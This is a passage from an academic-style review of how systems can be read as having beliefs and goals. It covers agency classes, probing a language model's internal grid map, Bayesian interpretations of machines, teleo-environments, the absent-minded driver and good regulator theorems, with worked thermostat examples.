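- Class III systems change the rule itself in response to their own past outputs: Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ).

Only Class III systems can be agents, though Kagan and colleagues don't claim that all of them are. They simulated one example of each class and plotted its output against a regularly varying input. A switch with two settings traced two fixed lines. A memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on past voltages, traced the same loop repeatedly. A memristor that also adjusted its own sensitivity traced a loop that gradually shifted. This test needs no assumptions about goals and works the same way for silicon chips and living cells.

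However, the classes may depend on the observer. The self-adjusting memristor has one internal variable that changes quickly and others that change slowly and set its sensitivity. Kagan and colleagues treat changes in the slow variables as changes in the rule. If we treat the slow variables as part of the memory instead, a single fixed rule governs the whole device, which then belongs in Class II. The difference in speed is a reason to draw the line where they do, but it is a matter of degree. Abel and colleagues described the same choice under adaptation.

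The thermostat causes trouble here too. Kagan and colleagues put on/off thermostats in Class I but "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although both terms usually describe a device that switches the heating fully on or fully off. In their simulation of a thermostat, a timer works the switch regardless of the input, so it doesn't regulate anything. And if fixed rules rule out agency, AlphaGo's move-choosing network can't be an agent, since it doesn't change while it plays. Orseau and colleagues used the same network as an example of something that strongly invites the intentional stance. (Another recent proposal, *A Matter of Time* (2026), looks for agency in how a system's parts decay and how it rebuilds them, which is closer to the life-based definition.)

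### Looking inside a language model

Behaviour can also mislead because a system may want something and be bad at getting it. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, using GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI language model. They gave it a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. It chose the best move less often on larger grids and those with more walls, which an observer could easily mistake for a weaker interest in the goal.

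When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Someone judging only by behaviour could attribute this to a slight desire for keys or to a false belief that the key was needed, and would have trouble choosing between them.

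Arghal and colleagues trained classifiers to read the model's internal activity. They recovered a rough map of where the model and the goal were, and found that the model's moves broadly fitted this map. We can then judge a move by the internal map as well as by the real grid, so a wrong turn can count as sensible if the map misplaces the model.

Rajcic and Søgaard had less success with a different method. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier that saw only the raw weights could not tell which task a network had learned. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded in a network. The experiment shows that networks can do the same task with very different weights, but researchers can still read the activity of a single network while it works. Arghal and colleagues could do this because they already knew the model's position and goal and trained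 their classifiers to look for them, and it would be much harder to find a goal that nobody suspected.

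## When a machine's states can be read as beliefs and goals

The researchers who read a map of the grid out of a language model's activity knew in advance what they were looking for. With a much simpler machine, whose states and rules we know completely, we can ask which beliefs its states could stand for. Simon McGregor began a programme of this kind in 2016, on what it takes to treat a system as if it were an agent. The programme leaves open whether a true agent needs something more. McGregor and colleagues think this is worth doing even for a thermostat, because if the sceptics are right that it isn't really an agent, we would still like to know in what sense it behaves like one.

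### Beliefs that update correctly

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, start with a machine that receives inputs and changes state. To interpret it, an observer supplies a model of some hidden world, which gives the probability κ(h′, s | h) that hidden state h changes to h′ and produces the input s. The observer also supplies an interpretation map ψ, which assigns a belief about the hidden world to each physical state of the machine. The two have to fit the machine's workings. If the input s takes the machine from state y to state y′, the belief assigned to y′ must be the Bayesian posterior of the belief assigned to y:

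ψ(h′ | y′) = Σ κ(h′, s | h) ψ(h | y) / p(s | y)

The sum is over the old hidden states h, and p(s | y) is the probability of the input according to the belief assigned to y.

One of their examples is a counter that goes up by one for heads and down by one for tails. We can read the count as a belief about which of two biased coins somebody is tossing. Suppose one coin lands heads 80% of the time and the other 20%, and a count of zero stands for even odds. A count of d then stands for odds of 4^d to 1 on the first coin, so counts of 0, 1 and 2 stand for probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.94. Each head raises the count by one and so multiplies the odds by four, as Bayes' rule requires. But the count can be read equally well as a belief about a 60% coin and a 40% coin, in which case 0, 1 and 2 stand for probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.69.

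A bacterium that tumbled whenever it had counted more falls than rises would contain a counter like this. We described it earlier as a cell with no beliefs, but between tumbles we can read its count as a belief about whether it is swimming up the gradient. The odds that it is swimming up are (7/3)^d if its readings are right 70% of the time and 9^d if they are right 90% of the time, where d is the number of rises minus the number of falls.

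The beliefs must be consistent but can be false. Suppose the inputs come from a device that alternates between heads and tails. The count goes 1, 0, 1, 0, and we can still read the counter as a reasoner who assumes that the tosses are independent and so never notices the pattern. In this respect the approach differs from the free energy principle, where the aim is to find a single belief map tied to the system's actual surroundings.

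Every machine has a trivial interpretation, in which the hidden world has nothing to learn about. Richer interpretations are surprisingly hard for a real device to satisfy. A counter that stops at 100 fails the coin reading, because another head should raise the odds and the counter has no state left to represent the higher odds. Noise is a bigger obstacle. Suppose that a fault can take a machine with finitely many states from any state to any other, whatever the input. Each state could then follow either a head or a tail, so its belief would have to equal the posterior after both. This is possible only if all the states carry the same belief, which never changes. Even a fault that occurs once in a trillion steps has this effect, since Virgo and colleagues show that, for finite machines, all that matters is which transitions are possible. They expect a similar condition to exist for approximate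 inference, and real hardware would seem to need one.

### Adding a goal

A reasoner of this kind has beliefs but no goals. Biehl and Virgo add goals by also requiring that the machine's outputs be the best actions, given the beliefs assigned to its states, in some partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The POMDP's rewards exist only in the interpretation, and the machine never receives them.

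They illustrate this with a decision problem that Edward Sondik published in 1978. The machine's state is a number m between 0 and 1. It outputs 2 when m is at least 0.1188 and 1 otherwise, and it then receives an input, which is also 1 or 2. After an output of 2, it calculates its next state as follows:

- After input 1: m′ = 9/5 − 72 / (5m + 60)
- After input 2: m′ = 12 / (40 − 5m) − 1/5

These formulas don't look much like beliefs. But if we read m as the probability that the hidden state is 1, they turn out to be Bayes' rule. Start from m = 0.5, where the output is 2. In the published model, action 2 leaves the world in state 1 with probability 0.5 if it was in state 1 already and 0.4 if it was in state 2. The probability of state 1 after the action is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.45. Input 1 has a probability of 0.9 in state 1 and 0.4 in state 2, so after that input the posterior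 is

0.45 × 0.9 / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.405 / 0.625 = 0.648

The first formula gives 1.8 − 72/62.5, which is also 0.648. If input 2 arrives every time, the machine goes through these states:

| State m | Output | Next state after input 1 | Next state after input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.648 | 0.12 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.612 | 0.105 |
| 0.105 | 1 | 0.227 | 0.638 |

The second input of 2 takes m below the threshold, so the output changes. After an output of 1, the state always rises above the threshold again, so the machine never outputs 1 twice in a row.

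The goal is harder to confirm than the beliefs. Biehl and Virgo rely on Sondik's proof that the policy is optimal, but the rewards in their table don't seem to fit it. Action 1 earns 4 in state 1 and −4 in state 2, while action 2 earns 0 and −3. When m is 1, the machine takes action 2 and gives up 4 units of reward. In return, the chance of being in state 1 at the next step is 0.5 instead of 0.2, which is worth less than 4. The table probably has a labelling error. Their general point still holds, because anyone who solves a POMDP in the usual way can build a machine whose states are the correct beliefs and whose outputs are the best actions. As printed, the example also shows that a machine can satisfy the condition on beliefs but fail the condition for a particular goal.

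### Goals and beliefs from behaviour alone

McGregor, timorl and Virgo leave out the machine's internal states and consider only its policy, which they assume the observer knows for every possible history. The observer attributes a goal and a believed environment together, as a single "teleo-environment", an imaginary world that receives the machine's actions and returns its inputs. At each step this world may also register a success, which the machine cannot see. The machine's policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher probability of at least one success. If it is optimal, the observer may treat the machine as believing in that world and pursuing that success.

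McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, prove that every deterministic policy is the only optimal policy for some teleo-environment. For example, a clockwork mouse that always turns right can be placed in an imaginary world that gives it a 3/4 chance of success at every step until it has turned left, and no chance after that. This mouse is certain to succeed eventually, but one that first turns left at the third step has had only three chances, so it fails with probability 1/64. For a policy that responds to inputs, the imaginary world also sends every possible input with nonzero probability at every step, so any policy that would respond differently has a lower chance of success.

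The theorem's converse is that a policy that chooses at random is never the only best one. Such a policy is a mixture of other policies, and its probability of success is a weighted average of theirs, so at least one of them must do at least as well.

If agents are systems that behave optimally for some combination of goal and beliefs, the clockwork mouse is as much an agent as a real mouse. (Armstrong and Mindermann used a similar construction when they gave a person a reward of 1 for whatever she does.) McGregor and colleagues think this casts doubt on whether behaviour can distinguish agents from other things even in principle, as likelihood tests such as Orseau and colleagues' try to do. That goes a little too far, because the test with the four balloons still works when "turn right for ever or lose all hope" is not on its list of goals, as it isn't. But the theorem does show that the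 test depends heavily on which goals are on the list.

### Updating as if success had not happened

After the system acts and receives an input, the observer can update the attributed beliefs instead of starting again. The rest of an optimal policy is always optimal for an updated teleo-environment. Like Bayes' rule, the update uses the system's actions and inputs, but it also assumes that no success has occurred yet, even though one may have. McGregor and colleagues call this value-laden filtering.

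In an example from McGregor and colleagues, a system needs to succeed only once. At the first step, it succeeds with probability 0.9 and enters world X. Otherwise it enters world Y without having succeeded. It cannot tell the two worlds apart. Action A brings another success in X, and action B brings a first success in Y. By ordinary Bayesian updating the system is probably in X, but it should act as if it were certainly in Y, because choosing A leaves the overall chance of success at 0.9, while choosing B raises it to 1. People reason like this too. If you have posted an urgent letter and don't know whether it arrived, you should decide how to send a second copy on the assumption that the first one got lost.

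An observer can instead describe the system as following ordinary Bayesian updating by attributing a different goal to it. Suppose success can occur only once. Under this description, the system gives X a probability of 0.9 but has nothing more to gain there, so it still chooses B. Both descriptions fit the same behaviour, so behaviour doesn't determine even the rule by which the beliefs change.

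If a policy is optimal, the way it continues after any possible history must also be optimal for the updated task. Otherwise, we could replace that continuation with a better one, leave everything else unchanged, and get a policy that succeeds more often overall. Beliefs that update in a nearly Bayesian way are therefore a consequence of optimal behaviour, so finding them gives us no additional reason to think that anything inside the system is calculating probabilities.

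### A driver without a memory

The proof assumes that the system can follow one policy up to a certain point and another afterwards, which a system with too little memory may be unable to do. McGregor and colleagues show this with a version of the absent-minded driver problem, which Piccione and Rubinstein introduced in 1997. A driver on a motorway with endless identical exits wants to leave at the second one, but she can't remember whether she has passed any. If she always turns, she leaves at the first exit, and if she always continues, she never leaves. She does best by choosing at random. If she continues with probability p at each exit, she leaves at the second with probability p(1 − p), which is highest, at 1/4, when p is 1/2.

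So her only optimal policy is random, which could not happen if her memory were unlimited. Value-laden filtering fails as well. Once she has passed the first exit, the updated task is just to turn at the next one, and a higher probability of turning would give her a better chance of doing so. She still turns only half the time, because she can't tell that she has passed the first exit and so can't change her policy then. We can say that she is trying to leave at the second exit, but we can't use this rule to give her beliefs that update as she drives.

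### Good regulators and their models

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". By a model they meant something that behaves like a simplified copy of the thing it regulates. Their theorem covers only regulators that are not, in their words, "unnecessarily complex". A more complicated regulator can do the job equally well without being a model in their sense. Researchers in artificial life have also built many simple agents that perform tasks with no apparent model. If every good regulator did have to be a model, the observer would have much less freedom, since anything that kept a room warm would have to resemble the room.

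Control engineers have a related result, the internal model principle. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) set out the four assumptions behind one version of it and find two of them very strong. One is that the controller runs without using its sensor readings once the system is on target. The other is that each state of the environment goes with exactly one state of the whole system. A heater on a timer might meet these conditions if it kept a greenhouse at a constant temperature by following the daily cycle outside. We can interpret the timer's position at 3 a.m. as the belief that the outside world is in one of the states that go with 3 a.m. Baltieri and colleagues prove that every controller with a model of this type has such a Bayesian interpretation. The interpretation is limited, because the beliefs change with time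 but observations never alter them. The principle does not cover a controller that has to react to noise to stay within a margin of error.

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) avoid these assumptions by requiring less of a regulator. It doesn't have to resemble what it regulates, but an observer must be able to interpret it as having beliefs. A belief here is a set of states that the environment might be in, without probabilities.

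A simple thermostat shows how the theorem works. It switches the heater on when the reading is 19 degrees or lower, switches it off at 21 or higher, and otherwise leaves it alone. At each step the room warms by one degree if the heater is on and cools by one degree if it is off. The goal is to keep the room between 19 and 21 degrees. If the heater is on at 19, the system cycles through four combinations of heater state and temperature: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20. This set, R, isn't empty, all its combinations meet the goal, and no step leads out of it. Virgo and colleagues count a system as a good regulator whenever a set like this exists.

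We find the belief for each thermostat state by listing the temperatures that R pairs with it. "On" stands for the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and "off" for the belief that it is at 20 or 21.

The main step in the proof is showing that these beliefs update correctly. Pick any temperature that the thermostat's present belief allows. Together with the thermostat's state, it forms a combination in R. No transition leads out of R, so the next combination is also in R, and the new belief must allow the new temperature. The new belief therefore includes every possibility that a careful reasoner would not have ruled out after the reading. It may include others, because Virgo and colleagues allow the system to forget. When the heater is on and the reading is 20, a careful reasoner would know that the room is at 20 degrees, but the state "on" stands only for "19 or 20". Conversely,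 beliefs that update correctly define a set that no transition leaves. Because every combination in R meets the goal, the thermostat, under this interpretation, always believes that its goal is being met.

The observer still has choices to make. If the goal is to stay between 18 and 22 degrees, the four combinations still form a suitable set, but so does a set of eight in which "on" stands for 18 to 21 degrees and "off" for 19 to 22. The observer can also read the thermostat as having a model of a room other than the one it is in, if it could regulate that room.

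Virgo and colleagues use a doorstop to show how little their theorem may imply. A doorstop has only one state, so it has only one belief, roughly that the door and everything else are in some condition that will keep the door open. This belief may be very complicated, depending on what might happen to the door, but it never changes. A detective is also a good regulator in their sense. She questions witnesses, looks for clues and rules out suspects until she can name the culprit. The model we attribute to her should match what she knows, because her success depends on how her state of mind changes with the evidence. Virgo and colleagues accept both readings as valid but call the doorstop's trivial. This is how they reconcile their theorem with agents that seem to have no model.

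### Which readings to take seriously

Dennett thought the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. McGregor and colleagues' framework cannot express this difference, which they regard as a crucial gap. It shows only which combinations of goal and belief are consistent.

The obvious way to choose between these readings is by simplicity. The imaginary world that tests the clockwork mouse contains a complete copy of the mouse's policy, so it is no simpler than a mechanical description. If we accept a goal only when it makes the description shorter, we can still say that AlphaGo's network has the goal of winning, while excluding worlds that merely copy a policy. But this rule cannot exclude mirror-image readings. For example, we can also read the thermostat as believing that its heater is a cooler and that its thermometer shows 40 minus the true temperature.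 At a reading of 19, it then believes that the room is at 21 degrees and turns on the cooler. This reading fits everything the thermostat does and takes only a few more words to state than the usual one.

Requiring the beliefs to be true would rule out the mirror image. Inverse reinforcement learning usually imposes a similar requirement by taking the environment as known. But then we couldn't describe mistaken systems, such as the woman who kept pushing an empty cup upright because she thought it was full. Explaining actions like hers is one of the main reasons to talk about beliefs.

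McGregor and colleagues suspect that the answer lies in bounded rationality, the study of what is best for a system with limited memory or computing power. The absent-minded driver gives some support to this idea. If she wanted the third exit instead of the second, she should continue with probability 2/3, so how often she continues is evidence of where she wants to go, but we can use it only if we know that she has no memory. Limits on the system also don't remove the clockwork mouse's trivial reading. If its policy is the only best one among all policies, it is also the only best one among those that a limited mouse could follow. It might work better to limit the beliefs we attribute, for instance to those the system has enough memory to hold.

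The doorstop and the detective suggest a third approach: asking how much the attributed beliefs depend on the system's state, and how much that state depends on what happens around it. The doorstop's belief never changes. The greenhouse timer's beliefs change, but never because of anything in the greenhouse. The thermostat's beliefs respond to its readings, though it can hold only two, and the detective's depend on everything she has learned. This order is sensible, and an observer could work it out without deciding how to measure simplicity. But the governor of a steam engine would rank above the thermostat, because the angle of its arms varies continuously with the engine's speed. The approach seems to measure how closely a system is connected to its surroundings, and a system could score highly without wanting anything.

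None of these rankings is enough to determine the goal. Virgo and colleagues mention that biology might determine it, if the good states are the ones in which the system still exists. That would introduce norms like those that Barandiaran and colleagues find in living cells.

None of these readings can also distinguish between beliefs that are true in exactly the same circumstances. In an example from McGregor and colleagues, someone who believes that a jar holds seven biscuits may not believe that the number of biscuits in it has a square of 49. Both beliefs are true of the same jars, so a map from physical states to states of the world treats them as one belief. But a person who has to work out the second from the first may hesitate or get it wrong. McGregor and colleagues think that explaining such delays and errors would require a theory of how a system processes information, and much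 more mathematics.
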